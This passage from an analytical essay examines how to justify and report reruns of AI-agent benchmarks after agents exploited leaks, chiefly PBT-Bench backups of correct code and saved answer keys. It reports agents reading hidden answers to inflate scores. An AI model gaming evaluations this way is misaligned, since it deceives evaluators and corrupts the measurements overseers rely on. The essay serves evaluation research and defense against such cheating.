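| Template completeness | 18 | 18 | 15 | 16.7 |
| Co-employment risk | 19 | 19 | 15 | 21.1 |
| Policy placement | 9 | 9 | 8 | 11.1 |

Wahi changed the setup for whole suites, so the result doesn't depend on which agents chose to cheat on which cases. This makes it a better basis for a causal claim than a comparison of exploited and clean runs on the same harness. The exploit also clearly could raise scores. One case in the contract suite had a faulty answer key that required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation. No honest review would produce that answer, but the exploited runs passed the case, so this is a rare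 instance where a log and a score are enough to show that an exploit was decisive.

The size of the effect is less certain because the clean setup removed both the saved answers and the file tools. Removing the answers closed the leak, but removing the tools could also prevent honest work. In one clean baseline, four cases timed out because the prompt still included an instruction to read a reference file that the agent could no longer open. All four passed after a change to the prompt. In a suite of 17 cases, four such failures would make the exploit's effect look 24 percentage points larger than it was.

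The results also come from single runs. Wahi found that repeating an unchanged suite typically moved the score by at most one case, so the 11-point difference on the smallest suite could be chance, but the 65-point difference is 11 cases, which is too many to be chance. The table covers six of the ten suites in the study. If Wahi selected them because agents had cheated there, their average inflation of 31 points over 127 cases is weak evidence about the other four.

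The table is therefore good evidence that the open setup inflated scores, but weaker evidence that the answer keys caused all of the inflation. Running the same 127 cases with file tools but no saved results in the workspace would separate the effect of the answer keys from the effect of the file tools.

### The same experiment on PBT-Bench

The leak in PBT-Bench, a leftover backup, is well suited to an experiment that compares runs with and without it. The backup has no legitimate use in the task, so deleting it should change little besides the exploit. The evaluators also have both versions of the harness.

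The experiment would be most efficient on problems where a backup was present. With 19 such problems, the minimum worked out earlier, the experiment would take 912 runs per side and cost about $870 in total. About 42% of the runs on the open side would read a backup. If single runs on a problem vary by 30 points, the 95% margin would be about 2.8 points for the effect of availability on those problems and 6.6 points for the effect of exploitation.

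| Design | Runs on both sides | Margin, effect on the benchmark average | Margin, effect per contaminated run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 exposed problems | 1,824 | ±0.5 points | ±7 points |
| 40 exposed problems | 3,840 | ±0.8 points | ±9 points |
| All 100 problems | 9,600 | ±1.2 points | ±15 points |

Running all 100 problems would cost more and give a less precise estimate, because the problems without a backup add only noise. The smaller experiment could also test whether the leak distorted the comparison between the two prompts, with a margin of about one point on the difference between their benchmark averages.

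## Justifying and reporting the rerun: hygiene or correction

Evaluators can have two reasons for a rerun. In a hygiene rerun, they replace runs because those runs broke the protocol, and they make no claim about how far the scores were off. In a correction rerun, they claim that a score was wrong and estimate the error.

Schools make the same distinction. A student who saw the exam paper in advance has to sit a new exam, and nobody needs to prove that the first grade was too high. But if the school has already sent the first one to a university, the university needs to know whether the grade changed and by how much.

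| | Hygiene rerun | Correction rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | These runs broke the protocol | The score was wrong by about this much |
| Evidence it needs | Proof of the breach, a rule for choosing runs that ignores their scores, and a clean audit of the new runs | Old and new scores, the uncertainty of the difference, and a reason to attribute it to the exploit |
| What would undermine it | Many false flags, or a choice of runs that depended on scores | A difference that chance or drift could explain |

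A single rerun can be both hygiene and a correction. The evaluator can state hygiene as the reason for rerunning before any new run starts, but learns the size of the correction only after the new runs finish.

### What a hygiene rerun has to show

A hygiene rerun can be justified even if the exploit raised no scores. An agent that compares a file with its backup is doing a different task from one that works out the rule from the documentation, even if both find two bugs out of four. NIST adds that open loopholes make comparisons less fair, because they effectively penalize the models that keep more closely to the intent of the instructions.

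Proving the breach requires a statement of what the protocol was meant to hide and a log showing that agents reached it. Jing and colleagues write that in PBT-Bench the documentation is the agent's only authority on correct behavior and the harness never exposes the reference solutions. A backup containing the correct code conflicts with that design.

A rerun rule ignores scores if a colleague given only the flags and the run identifiers could produce the same list of runs to replace. The any-of-three rule on PBT-Bench passes this check, but a rule such as "rerun flagged groups with implausibly high recall" would fail because the colleague would need the recall scores to apply it.

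The easiest step to forget is a second audit to confirm that the new runs are clean. Jing and colleagues report that no old run remains in any affected group, which shows that the merge worked but not that the new runs were clean. They also explicitly told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to cheat in 30 runs and found no hard-coded assertions or version checks, but those exploits are different from reading backups. Searching the 672 new runs with the original five patterns would take minutes. In the same groups, 57% of the old runs were flagged. If none of the new runs were, the rate of detectable backup reads would be below about 0.45%, at 95% confidence. A clean result is likely because the repaired harness deletes every backup.

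### What a correction has to show

A correction needs the old score, the new score and a margin of error on the difference. If the invented condition has 100 problems with three runs each, a complete rerun lowers its average from 0.76 to 0.61. If single runs on a problem vary by 30 points, as assumed earlier, the margin of error on that drop is about 5 points. The evaluator can report that the old score was 10 to 20 points too high if a control sample or runs from the same period rule out drift.

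Anthropic's changelog for Claude Opus 4.6 is a correction in this sense because it gives the old score, the new score and the number of answers that caused the change, though it doesn't give a margin of error.

Jing and colleagues published a fuller correction for the later fault that stopped agents midway. They list the figures they had given reviewers, explain what was wrong with them and give the replacements. For Claude Opus 4.8 under the Hypothesis prompt, the share of problems where it found at least one bug rose from 90.7% to 95.2%, and the share where it found every bug rose from 58.7% to 61.8%. Average recall barely changed, from 81.1% to 81.2%. The new figures also pool four runs instead of three. They also released a list of the interrupted runs.

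A correction should cover the conclusions that depend on the scores as well as the scores themselves. The old analysis counted interrupted runs as failures when comparing versions of the prompt, which made one version look worse than it was. After the correction, the list of property types in the Hypothesis prompt was no longer the main reason that the prompt helped Qwen 3.6 Plus or Claude Sonnet 4.6. This was the most important change, and a notice that covered only average recall would have missed it.

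### The sentence in PBT-Bench

Jing and colleagues call the rerun for the backup leak "a hygiene measure, not a correction for inflated scores". The evidence of the breach and the any-of-three rule support calling it a hygiene measure. They would support this equally well if the paired test had given p = 0.001 or if nobody had run the test.

The second half can be read in two ways. It may describe a motive, meaning only that the researchers' reason for rerunning wasn't that they thought the scores were too high. That claim needs no statistics. But the second half comes straight after the paired test and the phrase "no detectable causal effect", so most readers will take it to mean that the old scores were not inflated. A non-significant result isn't enough to show that, because the test omits half of the flagged runs and can't separate the exploit's effect from other differences between the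 runs that used it and those that didn't.

The main text is even less precise. It reports that Jing and colleagues reran the affected runs "with no detectable effect on recall", and a reader would naturally take this to mean that they compared the averages before and after the rerun. The appendix instead describes a comparison between exploited and clean runs in the mixed groups.

The published evidence would support this wording:

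> We reran these groups because some of their runs had read backup files that were supposed to be hidden under the protocol. We chose the groups without regard to their scores. In the 160 groups with both flagged and unflagged runs, recall did not differ significantly between flagged and unflagged runs (p = 0.31). This comparison does not show how the flagged runs would have scored without the backup files, so we do not know whether the leak raised the original averages.

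This concedes very little. The reported scores come from the merged data either way, and the rerun needs no further defense.

### When "hygiene" hides a correction

A sceptic could object that the word "hygiene" lets an evaluator play down the fact that its published numbers were badly wrong. In the invented example, the rerun moves the contaminated condition from above a rival that scores 0.65 to below it. A note saying that the evaluator "reran some runs for protocol reasons" would be true, but it would give a company that had chosen the model because of the old ranking no reason to reconsider its choice.

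Publishing both sets of scores answers most of this objection. If the average fell from 0.76 to 0.61, readers can see that the rerun was a correction, whatever the evaluator calls it, and if it fell only to 0.75, they can see that "hygiene" was a fair label. Both sets already exist, so publishing them takes almost no extra work. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), which compares four automatic scorers on 2,160 agent runs, follows a similar practice with human judgments. It keeps the original human labels beside the final ones, along with a history of changes to the labelling guideline.

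Readers can't tell from two sets of scores alone why they differ, since drift and luck also contribute. A vendor may also keep quoting the higher score. Marking the old scores as withdrawn and putting them in a separate table from the current ranking makes this less likely without hiding them.

The objection is weaker if nobody outside the project saw the old scores. The appendix on the PBT-Bench leak doesn't state whether anyone did. If nobody did, there was no public number to correct, and the old averages matter only as evidence about the leak's effects.

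### When the score decides whether to look

The opposite mistake is to rerun only when a score looks wrong. Suppose two models are equally capable and exploit the benchmark equally often, so both would average 0.76 over many runs. By luck, one scores 0.78 and the other 0.74. The evaluator finds 0.78 suspicious, audits that model, confirms the exploits and reruns it on a repaired harness, where it scores 0.61. The other model keeps its 0.74 and now leads by 13 points. The audit was accurate, but it created this gap because the evaluator used a score to decide which model to audit.

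Rerunning only when exploited runs score significantly higher than clean ones can cause the same problem. With the spread assumed earlier, a significance test would miss a real difference of 6.6 points 20% of the time with 160 mixed groups and more than 70% of the time with 40. This rule keeps contaminated runs most often on small benchmarks, where each run affects the score more.

Surprising scores are still a good reason to start looking for exploits. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends inspecting outliers in pilot runs, because an agent that succeeds only on the hard problems may have found a shortcut. Once the evaluator confirms an exploit, however, the search and the rerun rule should cover every condition, including those with unremarkable scores.

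Comparing results with other people's is a weaker safeguard. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends in *Best Practice* (2026) that outside evaluators investigate large differences between their scores and those reported by developers. This can reveal a badly configured model. But if the developer used the same exploitable harness, both scores will be inflated and there will be no discrepancy to investigate.

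### What current guidance asks for

The guidance is clearer about records and disclosure than about when to rerun. The Network comes closest to a rule by telling evaluators who find a problem to document it, assess whether it warrants "re-running affected portions of the evaluation", and record what they did about it. It doesn't define "warrant" or "affected", so an evaluator could replace 383 runs, 672 or all 4,800 and still follow it. Agent evaluations are also outside the document's formal scope, although it says many of its practices apply to them.

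It gives more specific advice on records. Evaluators should keep full logs, including those of any language model judge, and note the model version, provider, exact code revision and all settings. They should also tag each run with its purpose and its relation to other runs. These records would let an outsider tell an original run from its replacement. The glossary calls preregistration best practice, which for a rerun means writing down the plan before the new runs begin.

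NIST's own guidance is a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it in January 2026 under the number AI 800-2 and invited comments until the end of March. The practices are voluntary, and the Network's document was still citing the draft in July. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes several practices that bear on a rerun:

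- track results over time and debug the evaluation;
- quantify the uncertainty of the scores;
- consider reporting results for individual problems as well as averages;
- release transcripts, which the draft treats as an emerging practice;
- qualify the claims made from the results.

The Princeton researchers want transcripts released before anyone judges an agent's safety and its compliance with rules, because a final score doesn't show how the agent reached it. That reason applies to contamination too. The denial that PBT-Bench scores were inflated is too strong by the draft's standard of qualified claims.

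CAISI also gives advice on cheating that involves no rerun. Hamin and Edelman suggest that evaluators may be able to discard the offending runs when rule violations are rare, and build automatic failure into the scoring when they are common and affect many problems. This is workable if the evaluator chooses once for the whole benchmark, but choosing separately for each model could be very unfair. Suppose the threshold were 30% of runs, and two models like the one in the invented condition fell just on either side of it. The model just below the threshold would score about 0.70, and the one just above it about 0.49.

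The Agentic Benchmark Checklist helps mostly with proving a breach. Zhu and colleagues built it from a review of 17 widely used benchmarks, and its three parts cover tasks, scoring and reporting. It checks whether benchmark designers clear away anything left over from earlier work before a task starts and isolate agents from the correct answers. The PBT-Bench backups failed both checks. KernelBench, a benchmark of programs for graphics processors, also failed both because it left correct results in memory where an agent's program could read them.

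Under the checklist, a benchmark that uses a language model as a judge should also provide evidence that the judge is accurate and agrees with people. It would be reasonable to hold a contamination detector to the same standard, since its results determine which scores are kept. When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks, seven had flawed tasks, seven had flawed scoring, and all ten had shortcomings in their reporting.

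Users can see from Terminal-Bench's version numbers, described earlier, when a change to the benchmark means they have to rerun their agents. SWE-bench keeps the logs of submissions to its leaderboard, and Hamin and Edelman note that this allowed outsiders to assess the version-history leak after its discovery. HAL's stored records similarly allowed Liu to find and repair a scoring fault without running any agents. Neither Liu nor the outsiders had run the original evaluations, and they could measure the damage only because the old records were still available.

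### Ganhotra's audit trail

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes making such disclosure a condition of publishing any ranking, with the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The article is dated November 15 and has been accepted by the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. Ganhotra wants every score to come with an account of how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the evaluator did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. Evaluators should also publish a separate score for any cleaner part of the benchmark. Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' internal benchmarks, which outsiders cannot check.

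The main example is OpenAI's treatment of two coding benchmarks. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified and pointed evaluators to SWE-bench Pro. In July it audited the public part of Pro, with five engineers reviewing each suspect problem. It concluded that about 30% of the problems were broken and withdrew its recommendation. According to Ganhotra, it did not identify which problems had failed. Other evaluators therefore couldn't remove those problems and recalculate their own scores.

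Reporting a count of contaminated runs without listing them has the same drawback. Readers who know only that 383 runs were flagged can't check a flag, try a different rule or see which models the leak affected most.

Ganhotra mainly addresses faulty tests and answers learned in training, so the idea of a cleaner subset needs care when agents exploit a leak during a run. The subset should consist of problems where the leak was never present, rather than runs in which the agent didn't cheat, because those runs are a selected sample. For PBT-Bench, the fair score would be each condition's average on the problems that never had a readable backup. Jing and colleagues could calculate it from existing scores once they had listed those problems.

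Some evaluators can't publish everything, because transcripts may reveal private test questions or a company's secrets. In such cases, Hamin and Edelman suggest releasing a representative sample of problems, or at least the settings and the method used to search for cheating. Counts and averages by condition reveal even less, so secrecy is rarely a good reason to withhold them.

### A reporting template

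The template below covers both kinds of rerun. The right-hand columns show the template filled in for the backup leak, using the account in Jing and colleagues' paper.

| Item to report | What PBT-Bench reports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the rerun | Agents could read leftover backups of correct code | Nothing |
| Extent of the leak | "Occasionally" left by the patching program | Number and names of the exposed problems |
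| Repair | Backups always deleted; exact code revision named | Nothing |
| Detector | Text search with five patterns | False flags and missed runs |
| Runs flagged | 383 of 4,800, in six models | Counts for each condition; a list of the runs |
| Rule for replacing runs | All three runs in any group with a flag: 224 groups, 672 runs | Whether the rule came before the scores |
| Conditions of the new runs | The repaired harness | Dates, and any check for drift |
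| Audit of the new runs | No old runs left in affected groups | A search of the new runs for exploits |
| Scores | New averages, typically ±3.8 points | Old averages for each condition; the change and its margin |
| Effect of the exploit | p = 0.31 in 160 mixed groups | Direction, size and interval |
| Results not updated | 28 of 320 sampled failures, with the effect on the findings | Nothing |
| Old records | Reruns released in their place | The 672 replaced runs |

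For a pure hygiene rerun, the rows on the reason, detector, rule and audit matter most. The rows on scores and effect become essential if the evaluator makes any claim about score inflation, including that there was none.

All of the gaps can be filled without new agent runs if the old records survive, and the old averages are the most useful to recover. If single runs vary by 30 points, comparing the 672 old runs with their replacements would give the change in the overall benchmark average to within about half a point. This comparison would include the 64 groups that the paired test leaves out. Selection could still cause the comparison to understate the leak's effect, by up to 0.8 points if d is 0.3.

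The margin for a single condition is wider. If the affected groups were spread evenly over the 12 conditions of the six models, each condition would have about 19 replaced groups, and the change in its average would have a margin of about 2 points. For a condition with 50 replaced groups, the margin would be 3.4 points.

The counts by condition matter most where a conclusion is fragile. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 6.7 points from the Hypothesis prompt, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 11.4, and Grok 4.1 Fast lost 8.0 points, with an interval from 1.7 to 15.0. Both intervals come within two points of zero. Jing and colleagues don't name the six models with flagged runs, so readers can't tell whether the leak affected either comparison.
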